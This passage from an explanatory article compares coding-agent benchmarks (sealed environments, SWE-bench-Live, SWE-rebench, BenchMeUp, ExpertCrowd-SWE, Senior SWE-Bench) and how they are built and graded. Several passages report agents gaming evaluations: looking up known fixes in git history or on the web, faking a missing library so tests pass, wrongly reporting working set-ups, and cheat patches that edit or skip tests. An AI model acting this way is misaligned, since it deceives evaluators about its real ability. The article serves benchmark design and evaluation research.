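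An agent can sometimes tell from its environment that a fix already exists. One task in Cursor's tests uses a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed and went looking for the fix.

### Sealing the environment, and what it costs

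Cursor's set-up replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts, and restores the original for grading. It also blocks internet access except to approved sites for installing libraries. CAIS also hides the history but blocks only GitHub's addresses, and warns that stronger models may find the answer in other ways. Dan and colleagues let the agent's container connect only to the model, which is the strictest rule of the three.

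With the network closed, some agents that could not download a library made a fake one, and the tests in their container passed. Grading the patch in a fresh container caught this, because the fake library was not part of the patch.

Sealing also makes the test less like ordinary work. Programmers routinely look things up, and past commits often explain why a line of code is there. Some bug reports depend on a linked page or image. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that agents without web access may miss part of the issue, but considers the risk of leaked answers greater. Its rules also forbid commands that inspect the commit history, and an otherwise successful attempt that uses one counts as a failure.

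A sealed score may therefore be a little too low for a model that would have used the web only to read documentation. Jain recommends sealing only for benchmarks made from old public bugs. He prefers private code, where agents can use their normal tools because the answer isn't online. This argument also supports Cursor's own benchmark, but the reasoning is sound regardless of who makes the argument.

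### Repairing SWE-bench's images

A milder solution is to remove only the commits made after the bug report, so the agent can still read the project's earlier history. SWE-bench has done this in its container images, with further clean-up in early 2026. Cursor's experiment used images that predated this fix.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the repair at first cleaned the history of Python projects only, because of how the image-building code worked, so containers for SWE-bench Multilingual still held the fixes. Its team removed the remaining commits and retested eight models. None scored higher, and Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

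Old images still leak the fix through the git history, and CAIS warns that Harbor's official images for SWE-bench Pro may too. Clean images don't stop a model from finding the fix on the web, which Opus 4.8 did about six times as often as it found the fix in the git history.

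## Benchmarks with fresh, multilingual or private code

An agent in a sealed environment can't look up a fix, but it may still remember one from training. Sealing also doesn't widen coverage, and SWE-bench Verified still consists of old issues from 12 Python projects. Benchmark makers have responded by collecting new issues automatically, adding other languages and visual interfaces, and paying experts to write tasks with unpublished solutions.

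### SWE-bench-Live: collecting new issues automatically

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark that can grow every month with little or no manual work. The team started with 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 GitHub stars, then filtered them by activity and licence, leaving 2,609. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 of these repositories, all based on issues filed between January 2024 and April 2025.

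The team gave the slowest manual job, getting old code to run, to RepoLaunch, a program that works in four steps:

1. A language model finds the files that explain how to install the project, and chooses a base image with a suitable version of Python.
2. A set-up agent installs the project in a container and tries to run its tests. It can search the web if it gets stuck.
3. Another agent runs the tests again and decides whether the environment works. It tolerates a few failures.
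4. RepoLaunch saves the working container as an image.

During installation, RepoLaunch hides every library version released after the code it is installing. This prevents failures like the one in Astropy, where a newer library broke an old task. The team then checks for fail-to-pass tests several times and drops tasks with inconsistent results.

With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 19.25% of the new tasks and 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues suspected that agents had become too closely adapted to SWE-bench's projects. The same agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, even though the other projects have less code on average. But the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

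The resolve rate stayed about the same for issues from early 2024 to early 2025, when the model came out. If memory explained the gap, older issues should have been easier than newer ones. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Fixes in SWE-bench-Live change 103 lines on average, compared with about 14 in Verified. The agent resolved 48% of tasks with a fix of under five lines in one file, and fewer than 10% of those with a fix of over 100 lines. Human reviewers had also removed vague issues and unfair tests from Verified, while SWE-bench-Live relied on automatic checks.

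### SWE-rebench: more projects, less checking

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the cloud company Nebius, used a cheaper method on a larger scale. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. Filters left 153,400 candidates, and 21,336 of these, from 3,468 repositories, became tasks.

The pipeline uses a language model to install each project, without sending an agent into the container. The model reads the project's documentation, writes a list of installation commands, and corrects it using the error messages. It writes up to three lists per task. This produced a working set-up for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. On 18 trial tasks, three lists succeeded as often as one attempt by an agent (8 of 18), and the agent needed far more computing. After a success, the pipeline records the exact version of every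 library.

The team used a model trained on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified to review the tasks instead of reviewing them by hand, but the model was a poor substitute. In a trial, it classified the clarity of issues correctly 79% of the time, which is no better than labeling every issue clear, since 80% of the issues were clear. It identified only a fifth of the vague issues.

For its leaderboard, Nebius selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories. It tests every model itself, five times, in one simple framework, and marks results that include issues older than the model. In 2025, all seven models that the team compared scored lower on new tasks than on Verified. Five of them are shown here:

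| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The newer version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the older one by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but not on the new tasks. Contamination could cause this pattern, but the published percentages imply that there were only 105 new tasks, which is too few to be sure.

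Renewing a benchmark provides many recent tasks at low cost, but they are fresh only for models trained before the issues appeared. The evaluator also has to keep testing old models on the new tasks, because a lower score in a later month may only reflect harder tasks. Outsiders can inspect tasks once they are public, but there are far too many for anyone to review them all.

### BenchMeUp: set-ups that work only once

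An agent may report that it has built a working environment when the environment works only in the agent's own container. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a system that builds benchmarks from a written description. The system made 198 tasks of four kinds, including 50 Java bugs to repair. After each stage, it copied the agent's files into a fresh container and ran them again.

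In 108 of the 198 tasks (55%), at least one stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the fresh one. Of the 170 such failures, 82 happened because the build relied on something left over in the old container, such as a library the agent had installed without recording it. In another 47, the test scripts failed in the new environment. The agents then corrected their work until it passed, so the 55% is the share of tasks in which the agent's own report was wrong at some stage, not the share of finished tasks that are broken.

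RepoLaunch avoids some of these failures by saving the agent's container, including anything left in it, but anyone who rebuilds the image from the recorded commands may still encounter them.

A task can run in a fresh container and still be unfair or incorrectly graded. Of the 198 tasks, 180 met all of Bouzenia and Pradel's criteria, which included a real source and the expected test results. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand and found six whose overall check missed special cases. One of these checks accepted a patch that marked a test as skipped. Some other tasks stopped working after the team had finished them because outside software had changed.

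A finished task cost $0.79 in model fees and took 36 minutes on average. The checks seem worthwhile. OpenAI's Codex, using the same descriptions and the cheaper of BenchMeUp's two models, produced 200 tasks at $0.07 each, but only 10 met all the criteria.

### What another programming language adds

Microsoft later extended RepoLaunch to other languages. Li, Li and colleagues (*RepoLaunch*, 2026) used the extended tool to make SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, which has 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, compared with 300 tasks from 41 repositories in the older SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows how many candidates remained after each stage for five of the language groups.

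| Language | Candidates | Clear enough description | Project built | Test results readable | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 439 | 405 | 219 |
| C and C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 822 | 710 | 253 |
| C# | 1,400 | 437 | 402 | 383 | 136 |
| Java | 1,200 | 508 | 396 | 372 | 160 |
| Go | 700 | 300 | 217 | 206 | 138 |

A language model rejected more than half of the candidates for unreliable descriptions, and many others had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Building the projects, which is the hard part for people, was not the main reason candidates dropped out.

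Each language still needs its own infrastructure. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended Nebius's pipeline to 20 languages and had to deal with several differences from Python:

- Compilers and other tools. Old and new Java projects need different versions of Java's development kit, so the team prepared separate base images for versions 11, 17 and 21.
- Rebuilding. A C++ project has to be compiled, or translated into a program the computer can run. If the harness applies a patch and does not compile the project again, the tests run the old program and a correct patch fails.
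- Test results. C++ projects use several testing tools that print results in different formats. In Scala, the names and order of tests can change from one run to the next, so the team preferred reports in a fixed format.
- Separating tests from code. Some languages allow tests in the same file as the code they check. A program that recognises tests by file name can then leave them in the gold patch.

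On 103 tasks in ten languages, the low-cost installation method from the first SWE-rebench, a fixed sequence of steps, reproduced the correct environment 12.1% of the time in one attempt and 15.7% within ten. An agent succeeded 27.1% of the time in one attempt and 62.7% within ten. For the full dataset, the team ran only one attempt per repository, which succeeded for about 20% of repositories.

This produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories. Model fees for the set-up were about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task. The larger requirements were 26,400 hours of container builds and 26 TiB of storage, about 0.8 GiB per task.

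Scores in different languages are hard to compare. In a trial with 60 tasks per language, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 36.1% of the Python tasks and 15.0% of the Go tasks. Go may be harder for the model, but the Go tasks may also have more faults. A language model labeled some tasks as having problems, such as tests that require a name the task description doesn't give. Within three attempts, GLM-4.7 resolved 34% of a sample of tasks without such labels and 6% of a similar sample with them.

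Careful human checking takes far more work. According to Zhang and colleagues, 68 annotators spent about a year producing the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, a multilingual benchmark that experts checked by hand. Few outsiders could repeat that check, because it requires people who know each programming language.

Moving a benchmark to another operating system can also require a new agent framework. Li and colleagues collected 600 issues specific to Windows, but none of the three frameworks in their study supported Windows containers, so they had to write their own.

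### What screenshots add

SWE-bench Multimodal extends the format to JavaScript projects and screenshots of user interfaces. Suppose a user reports overlapping chart labels with a screenshot instead of a description. The model must process images, and the agent framework must pass the screenshot to it. To check its fix, the agent also needs a browser in the container and a way to see the result.

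Grading can also be harder, because a test that compares screenshots may fail when the font or browser version differs. The container image therefore has to pin both. The benchmark should also store the pictures with the task, because links may stop working and a container without network access cannot open them. SWE-bench Lite avoided these problems by excluding issues with images, but this also excluded many bugs that users notice first.

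### ExpertCrowd-SWE: new tasks written by experts

Benchmarks built from newer issues or other languages still have their answers in public repositories. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) present 100 tasks with unpublished solutions, covering 87 projects and 11 languages. The team works for Toptal, which connects businesses with freelance engineers and other experts, and so has a commercial interest in showing that tasks written by experts are worth paying for.

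Each task author chose a project they knew well, wrote a request for a change, and solved it themselves. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The container has no internet access and no later project history. Toptal published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

Most tasks in this benchmark require several changes, and an agent can get credit for some of them. Each task has a list of criteria, usually tests, and criterion i has a weight w_i. The weights add up to 1. If c_i is the score on a criterion, from 0 to 1, the basic score is

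w_1 × c_1 + w_2 × c_2 + ... + w_n × c_n

Two rules can lower the score. If the agent fails a criterion that the author marked as essential, its score cannot exceed a cap. With a cap of 0.60, an agent that earned 0.85 on the criteria would get 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have conditions that reduce the score to zero if the agent breaks them, for example by editing the project's own tests.

A grader can be wrong, so Toptal tests it before using it. The author's solution must score exactly 1. The unchanged repository must score 0, and so must a patch that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which the grader must classify correctly:

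| Control patch | Required result | Tasks that have one |
|---|---|---|
| A different correct solution | Pass | 35 |
| An attempt to cheat, such as editing the tests | Fail | 30 |
| A lazy patch that does little or nothing | Low score | 42 |

The alternative correct solutions guard against narrow tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But 65 tasks have no alternative solution to check the grader against, and a grader that accepts one correct alternative may still reject another.

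Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models, with five scored runs per task. The ± values are 95% intervals that reflect the choice of tasks.

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
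| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points on the same tasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (interval −1.4 to 9.7). The two models have different strengths, and their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, while Astra was more consistent and needed about a fifth as many steps.

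Toptal discarded and reran any run that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros alongside the 500 scored runs, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, the same as Astra. Zero is the harshest possible score for these runs, since some of the unfinished work might have earned partial credit.

Partial credit helps separate the weaker models, which rarely finish a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Grok 4.6 by 7.8 points on the main score but by only 2.8 on runs with full credit. However, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% while earning full credit in about a quarter of its runs, and an incomplete change may be of little use to the person who asked for it.

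Toptal also selected the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. This leaves room for better models to score higher, but the scores do not measure how often models succeed at ordinary requests. The selection may also have disadvantaged the models used to judge difficulty.

### Real-SWE and Senior SWE-Bench

ExpertCrowd-SWE's solutions are new, but almost all its tasks use public code that models have probably trained on. Real-SWE instead uses code licensed from companies, which is closer to the work of most software engineers, but it has only ten tasks. Each task counts for 10 percentage points of the score, and the standard error of a pass-or-fail score could be as high as 16 points. Outsiders also cannot check a task without access to the company's code.

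Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks, half of them public, from 12 open-source projects. It gives agents short requests that read like messages from a colleague, rather than long specifications like those in SWE-bench Pro. In one request, a user reports that a database's backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, and asks the agent to find out why.

A short request for a new feature allows many designs, and a fixed test may not fit all of them. Senior SWE-Bench therefore uses another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write tests for each submitted solution, following an expert's instructions. Before accepting a task, Snorkel AI runs this agent three times on the reference solution and three times on the unchanged code. The agent must pass the reference solution and fail the unchanged code every time. Using the agent typically adds 11% to the running time.

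A solution must also meet standards of code quality, which two language models help to judge. Opus 5.5 produced working solutions in 61.8% of attempts, but only 39.3% also met the quality standards. GPT-6 Astra's scores were 60.0% and 36.8%. These standards address METR's finding that maintainers would reject many passing patches, but language models can make grading mistakes that a fixed test would not. The tasks also come from real pull requests, so a model may have trained on the solutions.

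Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it benefits if they conclude that existing benchmarks are too easy. Toptal has the same interest. Neither benchmark is cheap to extend, because an expert must write each task and others must review it.

Keeping tasks private helps keep them out of training data, but readers then have to trust the company that runs the test. A leaderboard could reduce this problem by recording, for every score, the exact model and settings, all attempts including discarded ones, and the test logs. In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues warned that developers who test their own systems may report the best of several attempts as if it were a single one, which such records would expose. The platform behind ExpertCrowd-SWE already records every run in full. Publishing the records for private tasks would reveal the tasks, so an outside auditor would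 have to examine the records in confidence.
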